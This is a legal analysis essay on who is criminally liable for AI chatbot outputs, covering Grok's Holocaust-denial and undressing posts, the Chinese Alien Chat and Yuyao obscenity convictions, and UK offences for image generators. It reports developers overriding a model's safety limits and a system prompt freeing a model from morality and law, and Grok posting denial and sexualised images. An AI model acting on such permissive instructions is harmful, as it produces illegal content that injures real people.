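Neither England nor Germany exempts possession at home, so an English court would have had no reason to ask whether Anderegg kept his files there. Under section 160 of the Criminal Justice Act 1988, possessing an indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph of a child carries up to five years in prison, even if the child does not exist. A 2009 statute sets a maximum of three years for possessing cartoons and other images that do not look like photographs, if they are obscene and meet further conditions.

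German law punishes possession of child sexual abuse images that show a real or realistic event with three months to five years in prison. An image counts as realistic if an ordinary viewer could take it for a real event. The possession offence matters more in Germany than in England, because the German offence of producing an image without planning to spread it covers only real events. Someone who generates a realistic image at home for himself is therefore guilty because he obtains and keeps it. In the American case *Anderegg*, by contrast, the court dismissed the possession charge but let the production charge stand.

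The three test cases mostly fall outside these offences. The person in the holiday photo is an adult, and having a copy of a text that denies the Holocaust is not a crime in Germany unless the holder means to spread it. The campus case comes closer to an offence in England, where section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to possess, or view online, information likely to be useful to a terrorist. A saved chat could qualify. But the House of Lords held in 2009 that the offence does not cover information in everyday use, such as maps and timetables, so most of the answers in that case would not.

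### Outputs in an operator's logs

An operator that stores every output controls the files, but usually nobody there knows what a particular one contains. American law does not treat the operator as a possessor without that knowledge, and in Germany no individual would have the required intent. In England, control and knowledge that the logs contain images might be enough to establish possession. But an employee who never saw the image and had no reason to suspect what it showed has a defence, and the company is liable only if a senior manager committed the offence. The European hosting exemption may add some protection, if it covers content that a host's own model generated.

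An operator that stores outputs without looking at them therefore runs fairly little legal risk until someone has a reason to look. If a filter that often makes mistakes labels one output as probable CSAM and nobody opens it, the label is weak evidence that the operator knew what it had. But if the filter is usually right and staff stop reading its reports to avoid finding out, an American prosecutor could call that wilful blindness. It is unclear whether a program's label can count as the company's knowledge. Safety testers who keep forbidden outputs on purpose cannot argue that they didn't know what they had.

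Actual knowledge also triggers the reporting duties. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2258A, an online service that learns of apparent child pornography must report it as soon as reasonably possible to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children's CyberTipline and preserve the reported material for a year. The statute does not require services to search for such material. A knowing and wilful failure to report can cost the largest services up to $850,000 the first time and $1 million after that.

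The reporting duty applies to services that offer the public communication, storage or computer processing, so it probably covers hosted image generators. A developer that only publishes weights offers none of these services and sees no outputs to report.

The reporting statute does not list § 1466A, the law that prosecutors used against Anderegg. But the federal definition of child pornography includes computer-generated images that are "indistinguishable" from those of a real minor, so an operator must report a photorealistic output but normally not a cartoon. Reason's *A Constitutionally Dubious California Bill Would Ban Possession of AI-Generated Child Pornography* describes an argument that this part of the definition is unconstitutional because it does not require obscenity. An operator would be unwise to rely on that argument, because it cannot easily tell whether a face belongs to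 a real child and the penalties are for reporting too little.

Pfefferkorn (2024), in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, predicted that platforms would report all AI-generated CSAM, including images that the First Amendment protects, and overload the reporting system. NAAG's *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* (2026) lists roughly 36.2 million reports for 2023, of which about 4,700, or one in 7,700, were flagged as involving AI.

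Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 provides for a similar duty on services within its scope to report to the National Crime Agency. In the European Union, a hosting service must promptly tell the authorities if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. This duty applies more clearly to an image of a real child than to a wholly invented one.

Once staff have identified an illegal image, deleting it ends the possession. But an American operator that deletes the image without reporting it breaks the reporting law and may also destroy the evidence against the user who asked for it.

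## Who distributes or publishes the output

Distributing something means passing it to another person, and publishing it usually means making it available to the public. A user who forwards a generated image distributes it, however he made it. Steven Anderegg's second count, for example, concerns images he allegedly sent over Instagram. But with a hosted model, the operator's computers have already passed the image to the user before he forwards it.

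### Returning an output to the person who asked

As the statutes are written, the operator appears to distribute the output. Under the Protection of Children Act, a person distributes an indecent photograph if he parts with possession of it to even one other person. German law also punishes anyone who gives a single other person access to a realistic image of child sexual abuse.

A person can distribute illegal files even if a machine sends them. In *United States v. Shaffer* (2007), Shaffer kept illegal files in a folder from which strangers could download them. Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, compared him to the owner of a self-service petrol station, who distributes petrol even though the customers work the pump. A hosted image generator is also self-service, but its operator has no stored pictures to know about, whereas Shaffer knew what was in his folder.

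Whether the operator distributes the image also depends on who made it. If the user made it with the operator's system, the system outputs the user's own picture, much as a printer does. If the operator made it, sending it to the user looks like ordinary supply. The French offence of spreading sexual deepfakes, for example, covers bringing such an image to the attention of the public "or a third party", and the user who typed the prompt is a third party only if somebody else made the image.

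This hardly matters while nobody working for the operator knows about the particular image. It would matter if an employee reviewed outputs before delivery, or if the operator's filter flagged an image as probable CSAM and managers had decided to deliver flagged images anyway.

Returning an output in a private chat does not publish it to the public. France's highest court took a similar view of social media in 2013, when it held that insults on a Facebook page open to only a few approved contacts were not public. An operator could therefore give the same illegal answer to a million people in separate private chats without publishing it to the public. This argument is weaker if the operator stores one answer and shows it to everyone who asks a common question, because the stored answer is then effectively a web page.

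### Shared links and bots that post in public

Many chatbots let a user turn a conversation into a web page and send someone the link. The user decides to share it, so he is the obvious distributor, and the operator is closer to a host. But the user may not realise how many people he is reaching. In August 2025 Forbes reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 shared conversations with xAI's chatbot Grok, so a user who meant to show a conversation to one friend had made it available to anyone who searched for it.

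In the English case *R v Dooley* (2005), a man left illegal images in a folder that his file-sharing program opened to other users. The Court of Appeal held that he possessed them "with a view to" distribution only if at least one of his reasons for leaving them there was to let others have them, so knowing that others could take them was not enough.

When a bot posts publicly under its own account, no human looks at the output and then decides whether to share it. On X, a user could reply to a stranger's photo with a short instruction to undress her, and Grok would post the edited picture in the same thread. The user did not see the picture before it was public, but he wanted it and knew it would be public, so he has a weak defence to a charge of sharing it. The American Take It Down Act also starts to apply at publication.

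The operator's position under English law depends on a definition written for ordinary social networks. A person "shares" an intimate image if he gives or shows it to someone or makes it available, but the provider of an internet service through which an image is shared does not count as sharing it. X can rely on that exception when a user uploads a picture. It is less clear, and no court has settled, whether X can rely on it when its own bot generates and posts the picture. A prosecutor would argue that posts from the bot's account are X's own, and X would reply that the user shared the picture through the bot.

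### Offences that consist in saying something

An indecent image of a child is illegal whoever made it, but a conviction for Holocaust denial requires a person who asserted it. A historian who quotes a denier commits no offence, because she is not asserting the words she quotes. When a chatbot writes the denial, there may be no one who asserted it.

This problem is more serious the more closely an offence is tied to the speaker's own attitude. German lawyers define insult as expressing one's own contempt for another person, so it is hard to see how there can be an insult if no human felt or expressed contempt. By contrast, the English offence of stirring up racial hatred covers publishing threatening, abusive or insulting material that is likely to stir up such hatred, whether or not the publisher agrees with it. A publisher who did not intend to stir up hatred has a defence if he proves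 that he did not know what the material contained and had no reason to suspect it.

Under the Terrorism Act 2006, a person commits the offence of encouragement of terrorism by publishing a statement that a reasonable person would probably understand as encouraging members of the public to commit terrorism, if he intends that effect or is reckless about it. Publishing includes providing an electronic service through which the public can read the statement, so the offence could cover a chatbot's operator. But a person who was only reckless has a defence if the statement did not express his views or have his endorsement, and if that was clear in the circumstances. Parliament presumably had hosts and broadcasters in mind, but the defence fits a chatbot's operator even better, because the chatbot's statement expressed nobody's views.

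The Act addresses this by letting the police serve a notice on someone who is publishing the statement. If that person fails without reasonable excuse to remove it within two working days, the law treats them as endorsing it.

In January 2024, Jonathan Hall KC, the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, described in the Daily Telegraph how he had talked to bots on Character.AI, a service on which users design their own chatbots. One presented itself as a leader of Islamic State and tried to recruit him. Hall wrote that only human beings can commit terrorism offences, and that it is hard to identify anyone who could be legally responsible for what such a bot says.

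*The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, his annual report published in July 2025, treats radicalisation by chatbot as one of the hardest problems that generative AI poses for terrorism law. It recommends that the government consider an offence covering computer programs designed to stir up racial or religious hatred. This offence would apply to the person who designed the Islamic State bot, but not to the operator of a general chatbot that occasionally produces the same message by accident.

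On 9 July 2025 an Ankara court ordered the blocking of about 50 posts by Grok on X, and the city's chief prosecutor opened an investigation. Grok had answered questions in Turkish with vulgar abuse of President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, his late mother and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the republic. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, punishable by one to four years in prison. The court could block the posts without deciding who had made the insults, but a prosecutor would have to decide that before charging anyone. No charges are known to have followed.

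### The French case against X, xAI and Elon Musk

The French investigation has gone further than any other into who is criminally responsible for a chatbot's public posts. It began with two separate reports on 12 January 2025, in which a member of parliament and a senior official said they suspected that somebody was using X's algorithm for foreign interference (Parquet de Paris, 2025). On 9 July the Paris prosecutor's office assigned the case to the gendarmerie, the military police force. The suspected offences at that stage were altering a data-processing system and fraudulently extracting data from it, both as an organised group.

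In November 2025, a user asked Grok to comment under a post about a French neo-Nazi (The JC, 2025). Grok replied in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been designed for disinfection against typhus, not for mass murder. The bot corrected this in later posts, according to PBS. Three French ministers reported the post to prosecutors, and the French Human Rights League (LDH) filed a complaint (*Perquisition dans les locaux de X*, 2026). The League's president, Nathalie Tehio, called the complaint unusual because a chatbot had made the statements. Prosecutors added the post to the existing investigation and told AFP that they would analyse how the AI functioned (*French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'*).

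As the outcry over Grok's sexualised deepfakes of women and children grew, the prosecutor's office confirmed on 2 January 2026 that it would also investigate these images, according to *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026). On 3 February gendarmes searched X's French offices, with the EU police agency Europol present. The prosecutor summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to voluntary interviews on 20 April, as the platform's managers in fact and in law at the time of the events (Parquet de Paris, 2026).

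X denied any wrongdoing, and Musk called the search a political attack. Petrequin (2026) reported in *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over X's alleged "complicity* that the US Justice Department declined to help the French. Turki (2026) writes in *Elon Musk skips probe as France investigates X* that Musk then did not appear for his interview, and Noude (2026) writes in *Elon Musk* that Yaccarino did not either.

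On 6 May 2026 the prosecutor opened a judicial investigation, which put independent investigating judges in charge. The announcement by Parquet de Paris (2026) lists nine suspected offences, five of which concern data and computer systems. The table gives close translations of the other four.

| Suspected offence, May 2026 | Alleges complicity? | Compared with February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Complicity in possessing child-pornographic images of a minor, and in spreading, offering or supplying them as an organised group | Yes | The same, as two entries |
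| Spreading, through a public online service, a sexual montage or algorithm-generated content showing or voicing a person who has not consented | No | "Violation of a person's representation (sexual deepfake)" |
| Denial of a crime against humanity, "facilitated by the artificial intelligence Grok" | No | The same, without the mention of Grok |
| Administering an online platform to enable illicit transactions, as an organised group | No | Almost the same |

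Some English accounts miss the distinction in the middle column. Hendrix, for instance, also lists the February suspicions about deepfakes and denial under complicity, although the prosecutor's statement uses that word only for the images of minors. For those images, the prosecutor relies on the familiar theory that a platform helps its users commit crimes. For deepfakes and denial, the prosecutor can still argue that the people behind X and xAI committed the offence themselves.

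On the denial charge, the prosecutor had little choice but to treat the managers as principals, because an accomplice needs a principal and the user who asked Grok for a comment denied nothing. The phrase about Grok is still odd. The French Criminal Code defines an accomplice as someone who knowingly "facilitated" an offence by help or assistance, so the prosecutor has described the chatbot in the language of complicity, although a chatbot cannot be an accomplice. Perhaps the phrase means only that the managers committed the offence using Grok. It could also refer to human deniers whom Grok helped, but the prosecutor has not named any.

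French press law has another way of identifying the principal. When someone commits a press offence online, prosecutors pursue the service's director of publication first, provided that the message was fixed before it reached the public. They prosecute the writer as the principal only if there is no director to pursue. Courts justify this by the director's duty to check what he publishes, so a newspaper's director can be guilty of denial without having held the view or written the article. Of these legal systems, France's comes closest to having a speech offence that doesn't require a speaker.

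The rule also has an exception for messages that internet users post in a space for personal contributions. The director is not liable if he did not know about the message before it was posted, or if he removed it promptly once he knew. X could claim this exception for its users' posts, but a bot that its sister company runs is hard to describe as an internet user.

Applying the rule to Grok would still be new. The director's duty to check makes sense for a newspaper, where somebody could have read the article first. A reply that software writes and posts within seconds is technically fixed before publication, but no director could have read it in time. A judge might answer that the director could have switched the bot off.

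The prosecutor asked the judges to place three companies (X.AI Holdings Corp, X Corp and xAI), Musk and Yaccarino under formal investigation. This step requires serious or consistent evidence that the person took part in the offence, and it gives a suspect access to the case file. It is not a conviction or a decision to hold a trial. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) explains that if the five do not answer a summons, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect as formal investigation.

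The request does not match the nine offences to the five suspects. French law normally excludes companies from liability for press offences, so the denial count should concern only the two individuals. Yaccarino left X in July 2025, four months before the Auschwitz post, so it is hard to see how that count could apply to her. That leaves Musk, and the judges would have to decide whether he was in effect the publisher of Grok's posts.

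The judges have announced no decision on the request. In late August 2026, Noude reported that Johanna Brousse, who heads the prosecutor's cybercrime section, was calling in a forthcoming book for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, which suggests that he had not been by then. Earlier that month, *La justice française repart à l'offensive contre Elon Musk et X* (Godard, 2026) included an unconfirmed report that magistrates were considering whether to treat X as a co-author of its users' offences instead of as a host. Even if the report is true, it would matter less for the Grok posts, since no user wrote them.

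A French court has already tried an American internet executive, Yahoo's former president Timothy Koogle, over auctions of Nazi memorabilia on the company's site. It acquitted him and the company in 2003 because allowing the auctions did not amount to presenting Nazi crimes in a favourable light, and an appeal court upheld the acquittal. Musk's lawyers could similarly argue that running a chatbot does not amount to denying anything. But Yahoo's users supplied the objects and descriptions, whereas xAI's own system generated the denial.

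### Civil rulings on a chatbot's false statements

Courts in defamation cases have also had to decide whether a company is liable for its chatbot's output. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit in 2023. The answer included a false claim that Mark Walters, a radio host unconnected to the case, had been accused of embezzlement. Riehl soon learned this was untrue and did not publish it, but Walters sued OpenAI.

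A false statement to one other person counts as publication in American defamation law, so Walters's claim did not fail merely because the chat was private. On 19 May 2025 a state trial judge in Georgia gave judgment for OpenAI without a trial, for other reasons. She held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings about errors. She also found that OpenAI had not been negligent, let alone reckless or aware that the statement was false, and that Walters had suffered no damage.

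The regional court in Hamburg reached a different result about a public post. xAI's chatbot, Grok, had posted on X that Campact, a donation-funded German campaigning organisation, received taxpayers' money. In an interim order of 23 September 2025, issued without a full trial, the court barred xAI from repeating the claim, with a fine of up to €250,000 for violations. It reasoned that xAI had adopted the statement as its own by letting it appear on its chatbot's account.

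Differences in the facts and the remedies sought help reconcile the two rulings. Riehl was a sceptical reader in a private chat full of warnings, while Grok's post was public on a company account. Walters sought damages and had to show fault, whereas Campact sought only an injunction, which, as in the copyright cases, does not depend on what anyone at the company knew. Adoption in the Hamburg ruling depends on whose account carries the statement, but in criminal law a person can hardly adopt a statement he has never seen.

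### The question about the war

In case B, the user who asked a chatbot about the Second World War commits no crime when its reply denies the Holocaust. He would be guilty if he had steered the chatbot into denial so that the denial would appear in public, because he would then be using it as a tool. The operator publishes the reply, and whether anyone working there is guilty depends on the country and mostly on what that person knew.

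| | Before anyone complains | After a manager reads the complaint and leaves the reply up |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Guilty only if a manager foresaw such replies and accepted them | Probably guilty, if the manager had a duty to remove it |
| France | Possibly the director of publication, under press law | The same person, with a much weaker defence |
| England and Wales | No offence of denial | Stirring up racial hatred, if the reply is also threatening, abusive or insulting and likely to have that effect |
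| United States | No offence | No offence |

In Germany, an earlier incident could put a manager on notice of what a chatbot might say, as a complaint would. A manager who has never seen the bot say anything similar can credibly claim to have trusted it not to. That claim was harder for xAI to make by November 2025, because Grok had posted praise of Hitler in July and the company had apologised. Conditional intent does not require someone to foresee the exact words, but a prosecutor would still have to show that a particular manager expected more such posts and accepted them. xAI would point to the changes it made after July as evidence that its staff did not.

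German prosecutors might not be able to bring that case. The Federal Court of Justice held in 2016 that someone who denies the Holocaust abroad does not commit the offence in Germany merely because the statement could disturb the peace there. The legislature has since extended the law to some posts from abroad that people can read in Germany, but only if the offender is German or lives mainly in Germany, so the extension would not cover an American manager in California.

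## When building or configuring the system is the offence

The offences covered so far concern a particular picture or sentence and the person responsible for it. An operator's staff usually escape liability because none of them knew about that item. But whoever wrote the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, knew what was in it. Chinese courts have convicted people on this basis, treating the configuration of a chatbot as the production of what it later wrote. The British Parliament has instead made it a crime to build or supply certain image generators, even if nobody ever uses them.

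### The Alien Chat case

Alien Chat was a companion app on which young people paid membership fees to talk to AI characters. Two people, known in the Chinese press by the pseudonyms Wang and Li, built and ran it. They launched it in May 2023 using a foreign company's language model. Police arrested them in April 2024 after users complained about the app.

By then Alien Chat had about 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of them paying, and had collected 3.63 million yuan (about $520,000) in fees. Its users had accumulated more than four million segments of chat. Examiners randomly sampled 150 paying users and judged 3,618 of their 12,495 segments (29 per cent) obscene. The obscene segments came from 141 of the 150 users. The sample left out the 92,000 or so people who never paid, so it cannot show how much of the whole app's output was obscene.

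In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai convicted both defendants of producing obscene materials for profit. It sentenced Wang to four years in prison and Li to eighteen months. Both appealed. The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court heard the appeal on 14 January 2026 and adjourned it to consider expert evidence on how the technology works. It sat again on 21 May and gave its final judgment on 3 December 2026, keeping the sentences but changing the offence to "producing and disseminating" obscene materials for profit.

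It was the last of several changes to the offence. 刘 (2026), in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*, a report for The Beijing News, traces them for Wang.

| Stage | Offence named |
|---|---|
| Police detain Wang | Producing |
| Prosecutors approve his arrest | Producing and disseminating, plus illegal use of an information network |
| Police pass the file to prosecutors | Producing, plus illegal use of an information network |
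| Prosecutors bring the charge | Disseminating |
| Trial court, September 2025 | Producing |
| Appeal court, December 2026 | Producing and disseminating |

The changes had little effect on the punishment, because one article of the Chinese Criminal Law covers both producing and disseminating with one scale of penalties, and Chinese appeal courts may not increase a sentence when only the defendant has appealed. But the two verbs describe what Wang and Li did differently. Someone who disseminates material may be passing on another person's work, while someone who produces it is its source. The prosecutors had charged Wang and Li with disseminating, but the trial court convicted them of producing.

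The trial court had also accepted that the chats were not disseminated in the ordinary sense, since each user saw only his own. It is unclear why the appeal court added dissemination, because press reports gave the outcome of the appeal without the reasoning. The court may have decided that sending a reply to the one person who asked for it is dissemination. Or it may have been thinking of how the app promoted itself, with a ranking of popular characters and rewards for the people who wrote them. The first explanation would matter far more, because it would apply to every hosted chatbot in China.

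In the United States, England, Germany and France, a paid service that writes sexual text for adults is mostly lawful, so prosecutors there would probably not have brought this case. The reasoning about configuration could still apply to content those countries forbid.

### The system prompt as proof of intent

The trial court relied heavily on Wang and Li's instructions to the model. According to *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* (Zhang, 2026), the judges inferred intent from system-prompt wording that permitted explicit sexual content and let the model be "unconstrained by morality, ethics, or law". Wang's lawyer, Zhou Xiaoyang, argued that Wang had edited the prompt only to make the characters livelier and better at meeting users' emotional needs. The court found that the edits made sexual conversations run more smoothly and were not meant to improve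 the model's performance.

Zhou's explanation is hard to reconcile with the prompt. By his own account, reported in South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case*, the prompt included a line saying that explicit sexual content was "expected". A person could write that line for emotional realism and still know what the model would produce. Under Chinese law, as under German law, someone who foresees a harmful result and lets it happen acts intentionally, so a good motive would not have helped him much.

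System prompts are unusually good evidence because they are in plain language, much like a written order to an employee. If a developer makes a model more permissive through further training, the result is a file of numbers, and investigators have to infer the purpose from the training data or staff messages. A system prompt also applies to every conversation, which suits an offence concerned with a large body of material. The Shanghai court did not need to connect Wang to any single chat, because it had instructions covering all of them and a sample showing the result.

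But a permissive instruction is not always incriminating. A service for crime novelists or for sexual health advice might give its model the same instruction that explicit content is allowed, so the context has to show what the permission was for. In Alien Chat, that context included a safety review that checked the characters' background descriptions but not the conversations themselves. Successive versions of a prompt are also better evidence than a single version. An operator may have copied one version from an internet forum without much thought, but an operator who keeps rewriting the prompt has presumably looked at the replies and wanted something different.

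Operators can also easily avoid creating this evidence. An operator who picks a permissive model and writes no system prompt may get much the same replies. If courts come to depend on system prompts, they will convict careless builders more readily than careful ones.

The same kind of evidence could matter in case B, where a chatbot denies the Holocaust in public. xAI has published Grok's system prompts since May 2025. In July 2025, around the time Grok praised Hitler, the prompts included an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. That instruction encourages provocative claims, but it also requires evidence for them, and it is very different from an instruction to deny the Holocaust. A French judge would need to know what the prompt was in November, when Grok made the Auschwitz post, and who had approved it. In case A, a prompt instructing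 the photo editor to make every subject as sexually appealing as possible would be much stronger evidence against the operator.

### Would the model have written it anyway?

Zhou disputes causation, arguing that the foreign models available at the time were prone to sexual replies even without encouragement. If so, the system prompt may have changed little, and writing it may not have caused the obscene chats. The trial court disagreed, finding that the model would not have kept generating obscene content without the repeated changes to the prompt (Cao, 2026, *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk*).

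One can test this factual question by giving the same model the same user messages with and without the prompt, many times because the outputs vary, and comparing how often obscene replies appear. The defence would have a point if the rate in the sample, 29 per cent, fell only to 25 per cent without the prompt, but if it fell to 1 per cent, the prompt would explain nearly all of the material.

In practice the result would be less clear. Replaying the original messages ignores the fact that users respond to the model's output. If the character had declined at the start, the user would have written different messages or left. The foreign company may also have changed or withdrawn the model since 2024, and a test on its successor would prove little.

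Zhou asked the appeal court for experiments on whether identical prompts would necessarily lead to pornographic content. That was the wrong standard, because the court only had to ask whether the prompt made a real difference. In the sample, 71 per cent of the segments were not obscene, so it was already clear that the prompt did not necessarily produce such content. The court did hear an expert of its own choosing in May. Zhou told Southern Metropolis Daily that the testimony mainly concerned technical matters, such as whether large models have obvious defects (article reproduced in 网易's *大量用户跟AI聊天内容“涉黄”，App开发者、运营者被判刑*, 2026).

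Even a favourable experiment might not have cleared Wang. If the models were known to produce sexual replies unprompted, he knew he was selling sexual content when he connected one to an app and charged for it. The argument weakens the claim that he caused the content by configuring the model, but strengthens the claim that he intended to supply it. It would have helped him most against the trial court's verdict, which rested on production alone.

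Zhou also pointed out that the app was running before China issued its interim measures on generative AI in July 2023. This does little for his defence, because the app stayed online for eight months after the measures took effect that August. The court found that the defendants knew of the rules but neither carried out a security assessment nor registered the service.

The measures make service providers bear a content producer's responsibility for generated material, and the trial court also drew on this to explain why Wang and Li were producers. This step is more doubtful than the rest of the judgment, because an administrative rule can require a company to remove output or pay a fine without making anyone there a producer under criminal law. If the rule were enough by itself, every Chinese provider would be the producer of everything its model wrote, including outputs it had tried hard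 to prevent. The court did not go that far, because it also found that the defendants had steered the model towards obscene content and had played a decisive role in producing it.

### Private chats and willing users

"These are one-on-one chats between users and AI," Zhou told the South China Morning Post, and asked whether they had harmed anyone. The court accepted that the chats were private but held that the social harm was serious, citing the quantity of material, the number of members and the income, all far above the thresholds for prosecution. Xu Hao, a Beijing lawyer, argues that the platform is public even if each chat is private, and that unreviewed content can harm minors.

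Evidence that minors had used Alien Chat would strengthen Xu's point, but the figures from the judgment do not cover users' ages, and the sampled users were paying for what they read. However, the offence does not require a victim. Chinese obscenity law protects public morals, so a reader's consent is no defence, just as a buyer's consent is no defence to selling a pornographic film there. Zhou himself presented harm mainly as a factor in sentencing, where it has most force.

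User testimony showed that some users had led the characters into sexual conversation. Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, argues that the developers only provided a tool and at most helped users generate the content. He questions punishing the helpers when nobody has charged the users.

Yan's objection is strong because an accomplice needs a principal, and a person who writes sexual dialogue for his own enjoyment does not commit the Chinese offence, which requires a profit motive. If the users produced the chats and Wang and Li only helped them, there was no crime to assist. The verdict therefore depends on Wang and Li being producers themselves.

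The figures support both sides. Obscene material appeared for 94 per cent of the sampled users, which suggests either that the product was built to deliver it or that customers had come for it. But 71 per cent of segments were not obscene, which suggests that the model did not push every conversation towards obscenity and that what the user wrote made a difference.

The English downloading cases show that several people can make the same image, and nothing in the idea of producing a text limits it to one person. A user who steers a conversation and an operator who has told the model to follow wherever the user leads have both contributed to the output. Only the operator was paid, which is enough to explain why only the operator was put on trial under a statute limited to production for profit.

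### The Yuyao image service

The facts of a later case from Zhejiang province support the same legal theory much better. In July 2024 a programmer surnamed Zheng, who had worked on AI at a large Chinese games company, came across a foreign erotic chatbot and decided to build a similar product. He put together a team of six, who overrode an existing model's safety limits and launched a service on a foreign platform in January 2025. Users paid to choose a character, exchange sexual messages and then generate pictures. Police had arrested all six by September 2025.

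The service had produced more than 370,000 still images and 6,000 animated ones. Examiners judged more than 9,000 of a random 12,500 still images obscene, along with more than 5,000 of the animated ones. By October 2026 the Yuyao People's Court had convicted all six of producing obscene materials for profit. *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (法治日报 [Legal Daily], 2026) gives sentences ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months, with fines. Nobody appealed, and the judgment is in effect.

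The defendants argued that users chose the characters and typed the instructions. The court answered that users could act only within a framework the defendants built, so the defendants had substantive control over the output and directly caused it. In the Munich copyright ruling against OpenAI, the judges also asked who controlled the content of the output, but the Yuyao court was deciding a criminal case and had proof of what the defendants wanted.

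The presiding judge explained that "producing" means expressing particular ideas or feelings in obscene material by conceiving, designing or arranging it. This definition fits a user who describes the picture he wants at least as well as it fits the builder. The case for treating the builders as the producers is that these six had set out to sell obscene material, had changed the model to supply it, and had added a picture generator for the purpose. Wang, by contrast, could claim to have been selling companionship.

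Zheng's group took in about $24,000, less than a twentieth of Alien Chat's fees, yet all six members received longer sentences than Li. The judge also warned that output figures overstate guilt in AI cases, because a model can easily produce thousands of items. She thought courts should give those figures less weight and treat closed conversations differently from public ones.

Chinese prosecutors sometimes charge the users of a system rather than its builder. 马关发布's *用AI生成动漫角色淫秽图片售卖获利，陈某等7人获刑* (2026) describes a case from Jinhua, in the same province, in which seven people were sentenced for using AI software to generate obscene pictures of animated characters and selling them. In all three cases, the convicted people were the ones who made money from the obscene material, whether they had built the system or bought access to it.

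### Offences that punish the tool

A case based on configuring a system still requires harmful output. The Chinese courts had to find obscene chats and pictures before they could say who had produced them. A tool offence requires no output, because the crime is complete once someone makes or supplies the tool.

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* made it an offence, from 29 June 2026, to make, adapt, supply or offer a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". These are the fake images of adults that section 66E forbids people to create. A "thing" can be a program, a file or an online service. The maximum sentence is three years, which is more than magistrates can give a user for creating one of these images.

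The most important words concern the state of mind. A person makes or supplies something "for use as" a generator if a reasonable person, taking account of all the circumstances, would think so, whatever he privately intended. A developer who calls his app a fashion tool, and perhaps believes it, is guilty if an ordinary observer would see an undressing app. Zhou's argument that Wang only wanted more emotional characters would have had little chance under a test like this.

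The prosecution does not have to prove that the images were non-consensual either. Instead, the accused has a defence if he proves that he took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual use. A service on which adults make nude images of themselves is therefore a generator under the Act, and its owner has to rely on the defence. Checking that the face in an uploaded photo belongs to the account holder would presumably be a reasonable step, but a tick-box in which the user promises that everybody has agreed would probably not be enough.

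The offence also covers directors and managers who consent to what their company does or knowingly turn a blind eye to it ("connivance"). This is simpler than finding a senior manager who committed the whole offence. For acts outside the United Kingdom, the offence covers only British nationals and British companies or associations. A foreign developer that builds an undressing app at home is therefore not liable for building it, although a prosecutor could argue that offering the app to users in England is an act done there.

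Section 72 of the same Act creates a parallel offence for generators of child sexual abuse images. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* gives a maximum sentence of five years. The offence also covers possession, so someone who only keeps the software commits it. Not every section took effect on 29 June 2026, the date that the law firm Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) gives for the Act. In late August the official text of section 72, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, was still marked "Prospective", meaning it was not yet in force.

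### "For use as" and the general-purpose model

The words "for use as" in section 99 require a purpose that an observer can recognise, and a model made to draw anything is not for drawing nudes in particular. Many image models could generate a fake nude if nothing stopped them. If that ability were enough, the section would make criminals of most developers of image software, including the makers of ordinary photo editors. Kingsley Napley similarly reads the offence as aimed at software designed to strip clothes from pictures of real people.

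The child-image offence uses a slightly different phrase, "made or adapted for use", which the Prevention of Crime Act 1953 also uses to define an offensive weapon. Courts have held that a flick knife is made for causing injury, while a kitchen knife is not. A bottle becomes adapted for causing injury when somebody smashes it for that purpose. The 1953 Act also covers ordinary articles that a person carries intending to use them as weapons. Section 72 covers only things made or adapted for the purpose, so a general-purpose model would fall outside it even on the computer of someone who uses it to make illegal images, though he would be guilty of making the images. If he retrained the model on abuse material, he would have adapted it, and the retrained copy would count as a generator whether he kept it or gave it to someone else.

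Section 99 differs on this point because its purpose requirement applies to supplying as well as making. Someone who puts an unmodified general-purpose model behind a website called "Undress Anyone" has not adapted it but, unlike the company that developed the model, he is plainly supplying it for use as a generator.

| Conduct | Adult intimate images (section 99) | Child abuse images (section 72, once in force) |
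|---|---|---|
| Developing a general-purpose image model that can produce such images | Normally no offence | Normally no offence |
| Offering an unmodified model under a name or advertisement that promises such images | Offence, subject to the defence | Doubtful, unless the service around the model counts as made for the purpose |
| Publishing a small file that retrains an open-weight model to make such images | Offence, subject to the defence | Offence |
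| Keeping such a file on one's own computer | No offence | Offence |

The operator of a website that stores other people's model files has its own exemption from section 99. It is not guilty if it did not know that a file was a generator when a user uploaded it, and removed the file promptly on finding out, for example because somebody reported it.

The difficult case is a general-purpose service that becomes popular for digitally undressing people in photos, though its developer did not make it for that use. Because a hosted service keeps supplying its model, "all the circumstances" could include what the operator has since learned about its customers. Knowing that some users abuse a product does not normally change what the product is for, but the answer might change if the operator advertised the abusive use, designed a button for it or charged extra for it.

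Grok came close to this line in January 2026, before the offence existed. After the outcry over photographs it had altered to undress people, X limited image generation in public threads to paying subscribers, and the British government complained that this turned an unlawful capability into a premium service. An English court looking at similar facts today would have to decide whether the company was selling an image generator that people misused or selling the ability to make unlawful images. The evidence would include prices, complaints and the system prompt. The prompt would help show how a reasonable person would see the product, whereas in Shanghai it showed what the defendants intended.

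If a court found that a general-purpose service was supplied for use as a generator, the operator could still rely on having taken all reasonable steps. An operator can add filters, watch for patterns of abuse and close accounts, whereas the developer of an open-weight model has to take its precautions before publication. The Act provides separately for authorised testing of models.

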